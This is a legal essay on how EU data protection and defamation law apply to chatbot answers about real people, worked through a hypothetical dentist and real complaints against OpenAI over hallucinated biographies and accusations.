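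This works well when the assistant takes Lind's workplace from the insurer's list, but less well when the model adds the invented conviction, because the insurer neither supplied nor asked for that claim and the provider alone decided how to train the model. In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that developers and deployers often share aims and influence, which likely makes them joint controllers. *Fashion ID* would allow a limited form of joint control, in which the provider shares responsibility for generating the sentence but not for what the insurer later does with it.

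The insurer would remain responsible in either case, as the company with the Facebook fan page did. The insurer cannot change the model's parameters, but it can restrict the assistant to its own list, block statements about criminal convictions, or choose another model. The Canadian authorities did not examine products that OpenAI's business customers build, so their findings do not settle how to divide responsibility for them.

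Lind applies for a job at a chain of clinics. A recruiter there asks a chatbot about her past, and the answer includes the false conviction. The chain is the controller for this search because the recruiter is acting on its behalf. It needs a legal ground for looking Lind up, and it generally has to tell her that it has collected information about her from another source.

It makes little difference if the recruiter used a private account without permission. According to the HmbBfDI's *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023), organisations without rules on chatbots must expect uncontrolled use by their staff and may be liable for it. The authority also expects organisations to check answers for accuracy and discrimination. A person should generally make any decision that has legal effects, and needs enough time and freedom to reject the chatbot's suggestion.

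The checklist is stricter if the provider may use the prompts for its own purposes. Staff should then enter no personal data, and the organisation should in any case make sure the answers contain none. A recruiter who followed this advice could not ask a chatbot about an applicant by name.

When a recruiter uses a consumer account, the provider is responsible for generating the false claim that Lind was convicted, and the employer is responsible for asking the question, recording the answer and using it. Neither can excuse its own breach by blaming the other. Lind will often find it easier to approach the employer, because she knows where she applied but not which chatbot the recruiter used. If the employer kept the answer, she can request access to it.

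Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can download and run them. If another company uses such a model for its own chatbot, that company is the controller, because it decides what the chatbot is for, which instructions and filters it uses and whether it can search the web. The developer does not receive the prompts and cannot see or stop the answers. Similarly, the EDPB considers that whoever scrapes a dataset is in principle not responsible for another company's reuse of the data.

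The developer still has duties for its own training. If the model contains personal data, publishing it discloses those data to everyone who downloads it. If the developer later removes Lind's birth date, copies already downloaded will still contain it. The GDPR requires controllers to inform recipients of such changes unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and a developer often does not know who has downloaded its model.

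Someone may also run an open model on a home computer and ask about Lind out of curiosity. The household exemption then covers the user, and the developer has no part in generating the answer, so probably nobody has GDPR duties for it. Lind could turn to the developer only over the training or publication of the model. This leaves a gap in her protection, though a small one as long as most people use chatbots that run on a company's servers.

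### What a deployer must check

A deployer that did not train its model, such as the insurer, must still examine how the developer trained it if the model contains personal data. The EDPB derives this duty from the accountability principle in its Opinion of December 2024. Authorities should therefore check that the deployer made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully.

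According to the EDPB, the deployer should consider, for example, where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the training violated the GDPR. After such a finding, the deployer can hardly claim that it did not know about the violation. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risk that using the model creates for the people in the training data. An assistant that answers the public's questions about named dentists would probably need a more detailed check than one that rewrites instruction manuals.

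Unlawful training does not automatically make every later use unlawful. A deployer that relies on legitimate interest, the legal ground that weighs its interests against those of the data subject, must take the earlier violation into account, and a serious violation counts against the deployer. Filters or access limits that the developer built in and the deployer cannot bypass may count in the deployer's favour. The deployer also has a commercial reason to check how the model was trained, because an authority can order the developer to erase a dataset or the model itself.

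A developer's assurances are useful but not sufficient. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that process personal data must declare that those systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB allows authorities to consider this declaration, but the declaration does not prove compliance. The European Commission and the EDPB are working on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

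If the model can be shown to be anonymous, unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful. This is true even when the deployer collects personal data through prompts or retrieval, but the GDPR still applies to that data.

A deployer can rarely verify much of this. It usually has no access to the training data and would struggle to review trillions of tokens if it did. The insurer can send the provider written questions, look for decisions by courts and authorities, and document why it chose the model. A small company will presumably have to rely mostly on what the provider publishes.

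This check also covers only how the developer trained the model. Even if the provider obtained every document lawfully, the assistant could still invent a conviction for Lind. To meet its own duty of accuracy, the insurer also needs to test the finished assistant. It could ask repeatedly about the dentists on its list, along with some invented names as a control, and compare the answers with its records.

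## When a system may lawfully answer

A chatbot that states only correct facts about people could still break the law, because the GDPR requires a legal ground for using personal data even when they are accurate. Ruschemeier points out that correct information that people do not want published can harm their rights, just as false information can. A correct home address, for instance, could help a stalker find someone.

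Article 6 lists six legal grounds, but most do not fit an answer about someone other than the user. Marta Lind has not consented. The provider may have a contract with the user, but the contract ground covers only contracts with the data subject. No law requires a chatbot to say where Lind works, no authority has given it that task, and the answer is not needed to protect anyone's life. That leaves legitimate interest. Canadian law, by contrast, generally starts from consent.

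### The three steps of legitimate interest

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or fundamental rights override it. In its Opinion of December 2024, the EDPB applies this test to models in use as well as to training:

1. Interest. It must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. One of the EDPB's examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users. The user's own interest in an answer counts too, as that of a third party.
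2. Necessity. The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of serving it just as effectively.
3. Balancing. The controller weighs the interest against the effects on the data subject, taking into account the kind of data, the context, how severe and how likely the consequences are, and what the person could reasonably expect.

The EDPB names two kinds of harm typical of answers about people: economic, such as discrimination by an employer, and reputational, such as defamation. It adds that financial and location data can have a serious impact even though they are not special categories of data. Benefits to the data subject also count.

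The EDPB says that a notice in a privacy policy is not enough to make people expect a use of their data. It also considers whether the person has a direct link with the controller. Lind may never have opened an account with the provider, in which case the provider has no easy way to tell her what its chatbot does.

If the balancing test goes against the provider, extra safeguards can still change the result. The EDPB mentions output filters that stop a model from generating personal data. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

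A provider has to weigh interests in advance for categories of questions, because it cannot do so manually before each answer. It then has to document the result and build it into the fine-tuning, system instructions and filters.

### A minister's votes and a private address

Suppose a user asks how the housing minister, who also sits in parliament, voted on a rent bill. Voters have an interest in checking what their representatives did, and the answer is necessary for that because nobody can report the minister's vote without referring to the minister. The vote may damage the minister's reputation with tenants, but the minister's interests do not override the voters', because parliaments publish votes so that voters can react to them, and every member knows this. A link to the official record would let the user check the answer.

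The vote also reveals a political opinion, which is a special category of data, so the provider needs an exception under Article 9 as well. It has one because the minister made the opinion public by voting openly. That exception would not cover a vote leaked from a secret ballot.

When a user asks for a private person's home address, the interest depends on who is asking. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a taxi passenger in Riga opened a door and damaged a passing trolleybus. The police gave the trolleybus company the passenger's name but not the address. The CJEU held that wanting to sue someone for damage is a legitimate interest, and that the company needed more than a name to do it. EU law therefore allowed, but did not require, the police to disclose the address.

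But the company had explained to the police why it wanted the address. A chatbot user usually gives no reason, or one that nobody checks, so the provider can only consider what users in general are likely to want. Suppose 499 of every 500 people who ask for a private address are harmless and one intends to harass the person. If the chatbot refuses, the 499 lose some time, since an old friend can send a message and a creditor can go through a court or a public register. If it answers, one request in 500 exposes someone to a threat at home, or 2,000 people in a million requests, and no later correction can make the harasser forget the address. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar if harassers were ten times rarer.

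The request therefore usually fails both the necessity test and the balancing test. Neighbours and the postman know where a person lives, but few people expect anyone in the world to find out in seconds. Chatbots can also refuse, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all did when Futurism tested them.

### How the circumstances change the result

The same steps give different results for similar questions:

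| Question | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's vote on a bill | Public role, open vote | Lawful |
| Same minister's home address | The public role does not extend to the home | Unlawful |
| Address where a self-employed plumber receives customers | The plumber wants customers to find it | Lawful |
| Shopkeeper's bankruptcy last month | Suppliers need to know | Lawful |
| Same bankruptcy 20 years later | Old, and little present use | Unlawful |
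| Private person's salary | Financial data, no public role | Unlawful |

The age of the information also mattered in *Google Spain*. The notices about Mario Costeja González's debts were 16 years old when the Court decided the case. The newspaper had published them lawfully and could leave them online, but he could still demand that Google stop showing them in searches for his name. Age matters less if the person still holds the office or does the work that the information concerns. A surgeon's suspension ten years ago is more relevant to patients if the surgeon still operates.

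The same case shows why the fact that information is already online does not by itself make an answer lawful. A user who enters only a name can get an answer that combines facts scattered across many pages. The EDPB treats public availability as one factor, alongside the source of the data, the privacy settings there and whether people know that the data are online.

Two Finnish companies tested the limits of this argument before today's chatbots existed. In Finland, anyone can look up other people's taxable income at a tax office. The companies published the figures for about 1.2 million people in a newspaper and ran a service that returned a person's income to anyone who sent the name by text message. The Finnish authorities prohibited publication on this scale, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate the companies' freedom of expression. The companies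 had made public data easier to get, and a chatbot makes it easier still.

### Lind's workplace and date of birth

The workplace answer about Marta Lind is lawful. Patients have an interest in finding a dentist, and they need her name and clinic to find her. The clinic published its page for this purpose, Lind must expect people to look her up, and the answer may bring her patients. The answer also links to the clinic's page, so the user can check whether she still works there. The result could change if she were hiding from a violent former partner and had asked the provider not to name her workplace.

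The birth-date answer is much harder to judge. A date of birth is arguably harmless, and Swedish people-search sites have long published many residents' birth dates under Sweden's constitutional protection for registered databases. Lind therefore loses little if a chatbot repeats hers.

Still, the answer is probably unlawful. A user who wants to send a birthday card can ask Lind or her family, and a patient does not need the date. The EDPB lists identity theft among the risks of personal data in answers, and a Swedish identity number begins with the person's date of birth. The sailing club presumably listed dates of birth to sort competitors into age groups, and Lind could hardly have expected a chatbot to give out hers from those pages years later. The constitutional protection applies to the registered site, so the provider cannot rely on it just because the same date appears there.

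A prime minister's date of birth is different from a dentist's because it is a normal part of a public biography. The provider therefore has to distinguish public figures from private people. It can use rough signs, such as an encyclopaedia entry, and decline when in doubt. Some users will then not get a harmless answer about a minor author, but this is a minor harm compared with disclosing the birth dates of millions of private people.

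### Special categories of data

For some data, passing the three steps is not enough. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. To process such data, a controller needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). The exceptions most relevant to chatbot answers are explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and a substantial public interest recognised in law.

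The CJEU narrowly interprets the exception for data made public. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority (2023), it held that users make data public only if they have deliberately chosen to show them to an unlimited number of people. By that test, a trade union's spokesperson has made their membership public, unlike a member whose name appears on a leaked list. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that even if Max Schrems had made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it at a public panel discussion, this did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained elsewhere.

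The illness answer is only a guess about Lind's health, which raises the question of whether it counts as health data. The best argument that it does not is that the law protects data that "reveal" something, and a wrong guess reveals nothing about Lind's body. The category would also have no clear limit if it included every clue to someone's health, such as a photo of them wearing glasses.

The Court's case law supports the opposite view. In the Meta case, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that customers' online pharmacy orders are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customers themselves. The worry about photos of glasses concerns data from which someone might infer a health condition. The illness answer directly attributes a named disease to a named person, so it is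 health data even on a fairly narrow reading.

The answer is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and none does. Lind has not consented. Her posts contain no diagnosis, so she did not make one public even if everyone could see them. The provider also cannot tell whether the user copied the posts from a public page or one that only her friends can see. No public interest requires a stranger to know about a dentist's medical condition.

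Read literally, Article 9 could prohibit even answers that hardly anyone would want a chatbot to refuse. Suppose a woman asks why her elderly father's fingers are numb, so that she can decide whether to call a doctor. She knows who he is, the reply is about his health, and he may not have given explicit consent. A court could reasonably distinguish between explaining a symptom's possible causes to someone who cares for the patient and diagnosing a named stranger from their posts. The text of Article 9 does not make this distinction, so providers that answer such questions take some legal risk.

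### Can a chatbot wait for a request, like a search engine?

The CJEU faced a similar problem with search engines in *GC and Others* (2019). Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. The pages concerned, among other things, a politician's alleged affair, a man's former role in the Church of Scientology and another man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. If Article 9 applied to Google in the same way as it does to a website, Google would have had to check billions of pages before listing them.

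The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine must therefore examine a link when the person concerned asks it to. It must then normally remove the link from the results for that person's name, unless an exception applies or the link is strictly necessary to protect internet users' freedom of information.

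Chatbot providers have good reasons to want the same treatment as search engines. They cannot review every possible answer in advance either, and a chatbot that searches the web and summarises a linked page does much the same job. Without some exception for freedom of information, a chatbot could hardly mention that a minister had been in hospital for three months, even during a national debate about whether the minister could stay in office.

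Other features of chatbots count against waiting for a request:

- Google linked to statements that others had published, while a chatbot generates the statement. For the illness answer there is no page at all to which anyone else's duties could apply.
- A provider has more control before the answer appears. It can train a model to decline questions about private people's health, so a test based on its capabilities leads to more duties.
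- Anyone can search for their own name and see roughly what others see. Chatbot answers vary between users and conversations, so Lind may never learn that there is anything to complain about.

Ruschemeier goes further and argues that search engines and generative models are not comparable, because a search engine can delete or correct a reference, whereas a model generates a new text for each question. The argument is convincing for statements that a model recalls or infers. It is less convincing for a summary that links to its source page, because the provider can block the summary by excluding that page.

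Chatbot providers should therefore be able to rely on the freedom of information part of *GC and Others* when an answer about a public figure is strictly necessary to protect that freedom. They should be able to wait for a request, as the judgment also allows, only when the chatbot passes on what a linked page says. When the model itself supplies a sensitive statement about a private person, the provider should take reasonable measures beforehand. Its filters would not have to be perfect, because the Court's rule limiting a controller's duties to what it is capable of doing would still apply.

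### Criminal convictions

Under Article 10, only an official authority may process data about criminal convictions and offences, unless EU or national law authorises others to do so and provides safeguards. *GC and Others* applied this rule to search engines and held that the rule covers information about an investigation or trial even if no conviction followed.

After a request to remove a link, the search engine operator must consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how much time has passed and what role the person plays in public life. Even if the link may stay, the results as a whole must reflect the current legal position. If a court has acquitted someone, a list that begins with reports of the arrest is misleading. By the same reasoning, a chatbot answer that mentions the charge should also mention the acquittal.

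In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), the CJEU rejected a Latvian law under which anyone could obtain a driver's penalty points without showing a specific interest. Improving road safety was a legitimate aim, but the law went further than necessary. A public chatbot that gave out private people's old convictions would also disclose them to anyone who asked, and without a statute authorising it. Voters' freedom of information carries far more weight when a minister has recently been convicted of corruption. A dentist's conviction for billing fraud would fall between these two cases. It would matter to patients while it was recent and the dentist was still practising, but much less 20 years later.

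### Freedom of expression and journalism

The national exemptions under Article 85 cover journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression, and they differ between countries. They can allow a newspaper to report on a politician's illness or a businessman's conviction without the legal ground that others would need.

People who are not professional reporters can also invoke the journalism exemption. The CJEU held in the 2008 Finnish tax data case that an activity can be journalistic if its only object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, even for profit. In *Buivids* (2019), it accepted that a man who had filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube might qualify, but added that not everything people publish online is journalism.

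A reporter or blogger who uses a chatbot to investigate a minister can invoke the journalism exemption for that work. If a newspaper uses a business account and the provider acts only on its instructions, the newspaper's exemption should in effect cover the chatbot's part too. The provider of a consumer chatbot can hardly claim the exemption, because its system also does things like write recipes, so disclosing information to the public is not its only purpose. In *Google Spain*, the Court said that a website's publisher might be able to rely on the exemption where a search engine apparently could not.

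Even where the exemption does not apply, the public's right to information counts in the balancing test. The EDPB mentions that AI models can make this right easier to exercise. Ruschemeier argues that this interest, which the Court recognised for search engines, does not extend to models that people can use only if they pay. That objection is weak, because people also pay for newspapers and many chatbots have free versions. It matters more whether the particular answer contributes to public debate, as one about a minister's votes does and one giving Lind's date of birth does not.

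### The proposed article on legitimate interest for AI

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission also proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, which would include generating answers. By May 2026, according to Truth on the Market, a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, had moved most of this into a recital, which explains the law but is not binding. The compromise also dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered data subjects in return. In September, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that a recital does not give businesses the certainty they need.

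The negotiating position the member states agreed on 21 October again contains an article, now numbered 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it allows processing for the development and operation of AI under Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test remains. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object would apply whatever the legal ground. By contrast, noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the same text would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use AI, and that the safeguards add nothing because they apply anyway.

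noyb is right that the right to object already exists. But its main claim is hard to reconcile with the reference to Article 6(1)(f), since necessity and balancing are part of that provision. The greater risk is that companies and courts treat the new article as a sign that lawmakers have already done most of the balancing. That would make no difference to Lind's workplace, but it could tip a close case such as her date of birth.

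It would not make the illness answer lawful. The member states' text has a separate exception for sensitive data, but according to KIberblick it covers only data that end up in training material incidentally. Companies must delete such data when they find them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of answers. The May version expressly excluded data from prompts, and Lind's posts reached the model through a prompt.

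None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments in Parliament. Until the institutions agree on a final text and it takes effect, providers must justify their answers under the existing three-step test.

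## False statements and the duty of accuracy

A provider with a legal ground for answering questions about people must still make sure the answers are correct. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify, without delay, any data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

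### Accuracy depends on the purpose

Because accuracy depends partly on the purpose for which personal data is used, the same statement can be accurate in one place and inaccurate in another. Suppose Marta Lind worked as a dentist at a clinic in Malmö until 2012. A newspaper article from 2010 that places her there is accurate as a record of its time, but a current directory of dentists that lists her there is inaccurate.

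UK law uses the same wording. *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a consultation paper that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published in April 2024, applies it to language models with two examples. A tool that helps game designers think up storylines is allowed to attach invented facts to real people, but one that summarises customers' complaints must describe each customer correctly to be useful. The more people rely on a model for information, or to make decisions about others, the more its developer must design and test it for accuracy.

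The ICO also distinguishes legal accuracy, which is whether personal data is correct and up to date, from statistical accuracy, which is how often a model's output is correct. The law does not require a model to be right every time, and how often it must be right depends on its use.

On this approach, the sentence about insurance fraud is inaccurate in the conviction answer, because the user asked for a profile of Lind, but not in the story answer, because the user asked for fiction. Not everyone accepts such a generous rule for creative uses. The ICO's response to the consultation, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, reports that people in the creative industries feared being misrepresented, while a law firm replied that nobody presents such content as fact. The ICO kept its position.

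The illness answer is harder to classify because it is a guess, and the ICO accepts that opinions need not be factually correct. But "probably" means more likely than not, and tiredness, numb fingers and hospital appointments hardly make multiple sclerosis more likely than all other explanations combined. The estimate is therefore wrong even if Lind turns out to have the disease.

### Three complaints against OpenAI

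Łukasz Olejnik, an independent researcher on security and privacy, asked ChatGPT for his biography. The answer gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers, and another passage credited him with several articles he had not written. In March 2023 he asked OpenAI for access to his data and for a correction. OpenAI first blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name and considered the matter settled. In April OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely word, which may not be the most accurate one, and that OpenAI warns users about this. It said it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name.

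Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski, took the case to the Polish authority in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023). He argued that OpenAI could build a filter that checks answers against a list of corrected facts, since it could already block names.

The second complainant repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his own date of birth and got wrong answers. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes him only as a public figure, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the complainant (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It said it could block data on certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him, and that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". According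 to noyb, OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it processed about him, where they came from and who received them.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the full answer, in which the two supposed victims were boys aged 7 and 10, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, Holmen was also convicted of attempting to murder his third son, and media across Norway covered the case. The age gap between Holmen's sons is similar to the one in the answer. He has never been accused of a crime and has no public role.

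Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply that did not address his case. After noyb filed its complaint, OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it was still reviewing the complaint, and that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search.

The three complaints rely on different provisions and ask for different things:

| Complaint | Articles invoked | What the complainant asked for |
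|---|---|---|
| Olejnik, Poland, August 2023 | 5(1)(a), 12, 15, 16 and 25(1), with 5(1)(d) in the reasoning | Orders to grant access, correct the data and submit OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT's data protection risks |
| Schrems, Austria, April 2024 | 5, 15 and 16 | An investigation, orders to answer his access request and comply with the GDPR, and a fine |
| Holmen, Norway, March 2025 | 5(1)(d) | Orders to delete the answer and fine-tune the model, a temporary restriction on processing his data, and a fine |

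Olejnik's complaint is the broadest because it cites Article 12, which covers how a controller must respond to requests, and Article 25, which requires a controller to build data protection into a product from the start. Holmen's complaint concerns only accuracy. According to noyb, the Irish authority had taken it over as lead authority by June 2025.

### Likely text, warnings and databases

In its replies, OpenAI argues that a language model generates likely text rather than verified facts, that the company warns users of errors, and that it cannot correct a single statement as it could in a database. Other providers could make the same arguments.

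The argument about likely text explains how errors arise, but it is a legal defence only if producing likely text is also the purpose of the processing. The European taskforce on ChatGPT partly accepted this in its May 2024 report. *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, says the purpose of the processing is to train the model, not to provide accurate information. This makes sense for training text, because a model can learn grammar from a novel or a mistaken forum post, and nobody consults the training text to learn about the people it mentions.

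Answers are different because people read them for information. The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* reports the taskforce's finding that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate, including answers about individuals. OpenAI told Olejnik that it was working to make its models more accurate, which it would have little reason to do if it offered ChatGPT only as a source of plausible sentences. A provider therefore cannot avoid the accuracy principle by describing its purpose narrowly when it knows that people use the product to look things up.

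The most disputed point is whether warning users is enough. OpenAI's terms state that output may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb calls the notice in ChatGPT tiny and argues that a disclaimer cannot override a legal duty. The taskforce wants providers to tell users explicitly that the text may be "biased or made up", according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. But Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* quotes the taskforce's finding that such measures are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

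The taskforce and noyb are right about this. A provider owes the duty of accuracy to Lind, but it addresses the warning to the user. Lind has not agreed to the warning and may never see it. A credit agency that printed "may contain errors" on every report would still have to correct a false entry about an unpaid debt. A general warning also covers true and false sentences alike, so it does not help the reader find the false ones. Telling users to check the answer elsewhere does not solve this either. The Canadian authorities found such checks impractical when an answer cites no sources.

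It would be more useful to warn readers, beside the alleged conviction, that the system found no source for it. That would at least make them doubt that particular claim. The ICO suggests confidence scores, labels and research into whether users understand a tool's limits. In response to the ICO's consultation, a law firm objected that developers might put fewer resources into making their models accurate if disclaimers alone were enough. The ICO has since acknowledged that many of the measures it proposed have technical limits or lack robust testing.

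The database argument has some support in legal commentary. Gawronski himself quotes a Polish commentary under which a controller need not search systematically for errors, because there is too much data and checking it is difficult, but must respond to signs that something is wrong. A provider could conclude that it need only act after a complaint. But the rule fits a chatbot less well than a company that stores facts received from others, because the provider's own system can create the error while answering, and the person concerned may never hear of it. Even under this rule, OpenAI had a duty to act once Olejnik told it exactly which title and date were wrong.

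In the consultation, developers also said that they could not check whether the personal data in their training text were true, because they had nothing reliable to compare them with. The ICO accepted that such checks have limits but said that accurate training data can reduce errors, though it does not prevent hallucinations. Better training text might have helped a German court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal, apparently because it confused him with the people in his articles. It would do little about Lind's conviction, which appears in no training text.

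Some developers wanted deployers and users to bear most of the responsibility, arguing that they alone decide what to use a model for. A respondent from the financial sector disagreed, arguing that the quality of the output still depends mainly on the developer. A consumer chatbot has no separate deployer who could bear this responsibility.

noyb's complaint for Holmen leaves one gap. noyb argues that the answer was false, that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent this, and that it therefore broke the law. The conclusion follows only if there was a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take, and the complaint does not name one that would have prevented the answer. noyb's earlier complaint for Schrems is stronger on this point, because noyb says there that ChatGPT should have told users it did not have his date of birth.

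### When some answers are right and others wrong

A directory entry is either right or wrong, but a chatbot can give a correct date to one user and a wrong one to the next. Suppose it gives the wrong date of birth for a member of parliament in 30% of its answers, and ten users ask. The probability that all ten get the right date is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. There is therefore a 97% chance of at least one error. More generally, if a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance that n users see at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

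| Share of wrong answers | 10 users | 100 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so it does not apply to a system that always picks the top-scoring token.

The politician could easily miss the problem. If she asks three times, there is a 34% chance that all three answers are correct. She would have to ask nine times to have at least a 95% chance of seeing an error. A provider that receives her complaint and tests the question once could also conclude that nothing is wrong.

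The calculation also makes it harder to say what "accurate" means for such a system. noyb argues that a system that cannot produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals. If that means no user may ever see an error, even an error rate of 0.1% is too high, because if 5,000 people asked, at least one would almost certainly get a wrong date. Hardly any directory or newspaper could meet that standard, and the duty to take "every reasonable step" suggests that lawmakers did not expect complete accuracy.

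Judging accuracy by an average over all answers would be too lenient. If a chatbot always gave the right date for 99 politicians and always gave the wrong one for the hundredth, it would be right 99% of the time, but that would not help the hundredth politician. noyb cited a newspaper report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. Those figures are now old, and even current averages would not show how often a chatbot is wrong about Schrems or Holmen.

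It is more convincing to treat each false answer that reads as fact as inaccurate data, and then to ask whether the provider could reasonably have prevented or corrected it. What is reasonable depends on the harm as well as the error rate. A wrong date of birth in 30% of answers is mostly a nuisance. A false claim of a fraud conviction in 0.1% of answers could drive patients away from Lind, and with 1,000 enquiries someone would probably read it. A provider should therefore do more to prevent the false fraud claim, even though it is 300 times rarer.

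### Retrieval and declining to answer

OpenAI pointed to online search when it responded to Holmen's complaint. Search makes many answers more accurate, since a page with the right date is usually a better source than a model's parameters. But not every question triggers a search, and a search for a private person may find only pages about other people with the same name. The old error can also remain in the model. According to heise online, noyb suspects that the training data still contain whatever led to the story about Holmen. If so, a product that uses the same model without search could repeat the story.

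A model can also produce false statements from correct pages. In January 2026, a Google search for a German publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google generates above its search results. It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, with references to subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The Munich Regional Court found in LG München I (2026) that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious company that the summary associated it with. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

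Retrieval alone therefore does not satisfy the accuracy principle, but it makes a further check possible. The court observed that Google could compare its summary with the pages it was based on, without contacting their authors. The same check would be a reasonable step under the GDPR for answers about people. If no retrieved page supports a statement about a conviction, the system could remove it. The system would still repeat mistakes in the pages, and it would need a way to distinguish people with the same name.

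Declining to answer is the surest way to avoid a false statement, but a provider need not decline every question about people. It could have the system generate the politician's date of birth five times and show a date only if at least four results agree. If 70% of the results are correct and the wrong ones are spread over many dates, the system would give the right date in about 53% of cases, decline in about 47%, and almost never give a wrong one.

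The method works less well if the wrong results agree. If all the errors named the same wrong date, about 3% of users would still see it, compared with 30% before. If the model always produced that date, the check would never catch it. The method also requires five times as much computation and withholds many correct answers. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefit for a date of birth, but not for an accusation of murder.

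The balance clearly favours declining to generate accusations against private individuals. A chatbot could rarely state Lind's convictions lawfully even if she had any, so a rule against generating such claims without a reliable source would block almost no useful answers. The ICO also expects deployers to consider restricting certain questions and filtering output. This fills a gap in noyb's argument for Holmen. If OpenAI could reasonably have stopped ChatGPT from accusing a private person of murder without a source, and did not, it breached Article 5(1)(d) regardless of any warning below the answer.

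### Defamation law

People can also sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Unlike the GDPR, the rules on such statements also protect companies and associations, and several of the first rulings on AI involve such organizations. The outcomes of these rulings differ sharply between the United States and Germany.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in an unrelated lawsuit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed the case on three grounds:

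- No defamatory meaning. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. As MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports, the judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be wrong.
- No fault. Walters is a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says that he could not even prove negligence.
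- No damages that he could recover.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI in Georgia far more than they would under the GDPR. One reason is that the court considered a particular reader, a journalist who had seen the warnings, while the taskforce considered ChatGPT's users in general. The judgment gives providers less support when an employer reads a short, confidently worded profile of an applicant. The role of fault also differs. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court refused to hold a company liable merely because its model hallucinates, and implied that taking measures against hallucinations rules out actual malice.

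Fault is hard to apply to a chatbot because software has no intentions. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing or releasing the model, or failed to correct a false statement after someone reported it. A plaintiff would then have a much better case if the chatbot repeated the false answer after they had complained to the provider.

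In Germany, a person or organisation can demand that someone stop spreading a false statement of fact about them, and they don't have to prove fault. In August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any state money. The Hamburg Regional Court prohibited the operator of Grok's account from repeating the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

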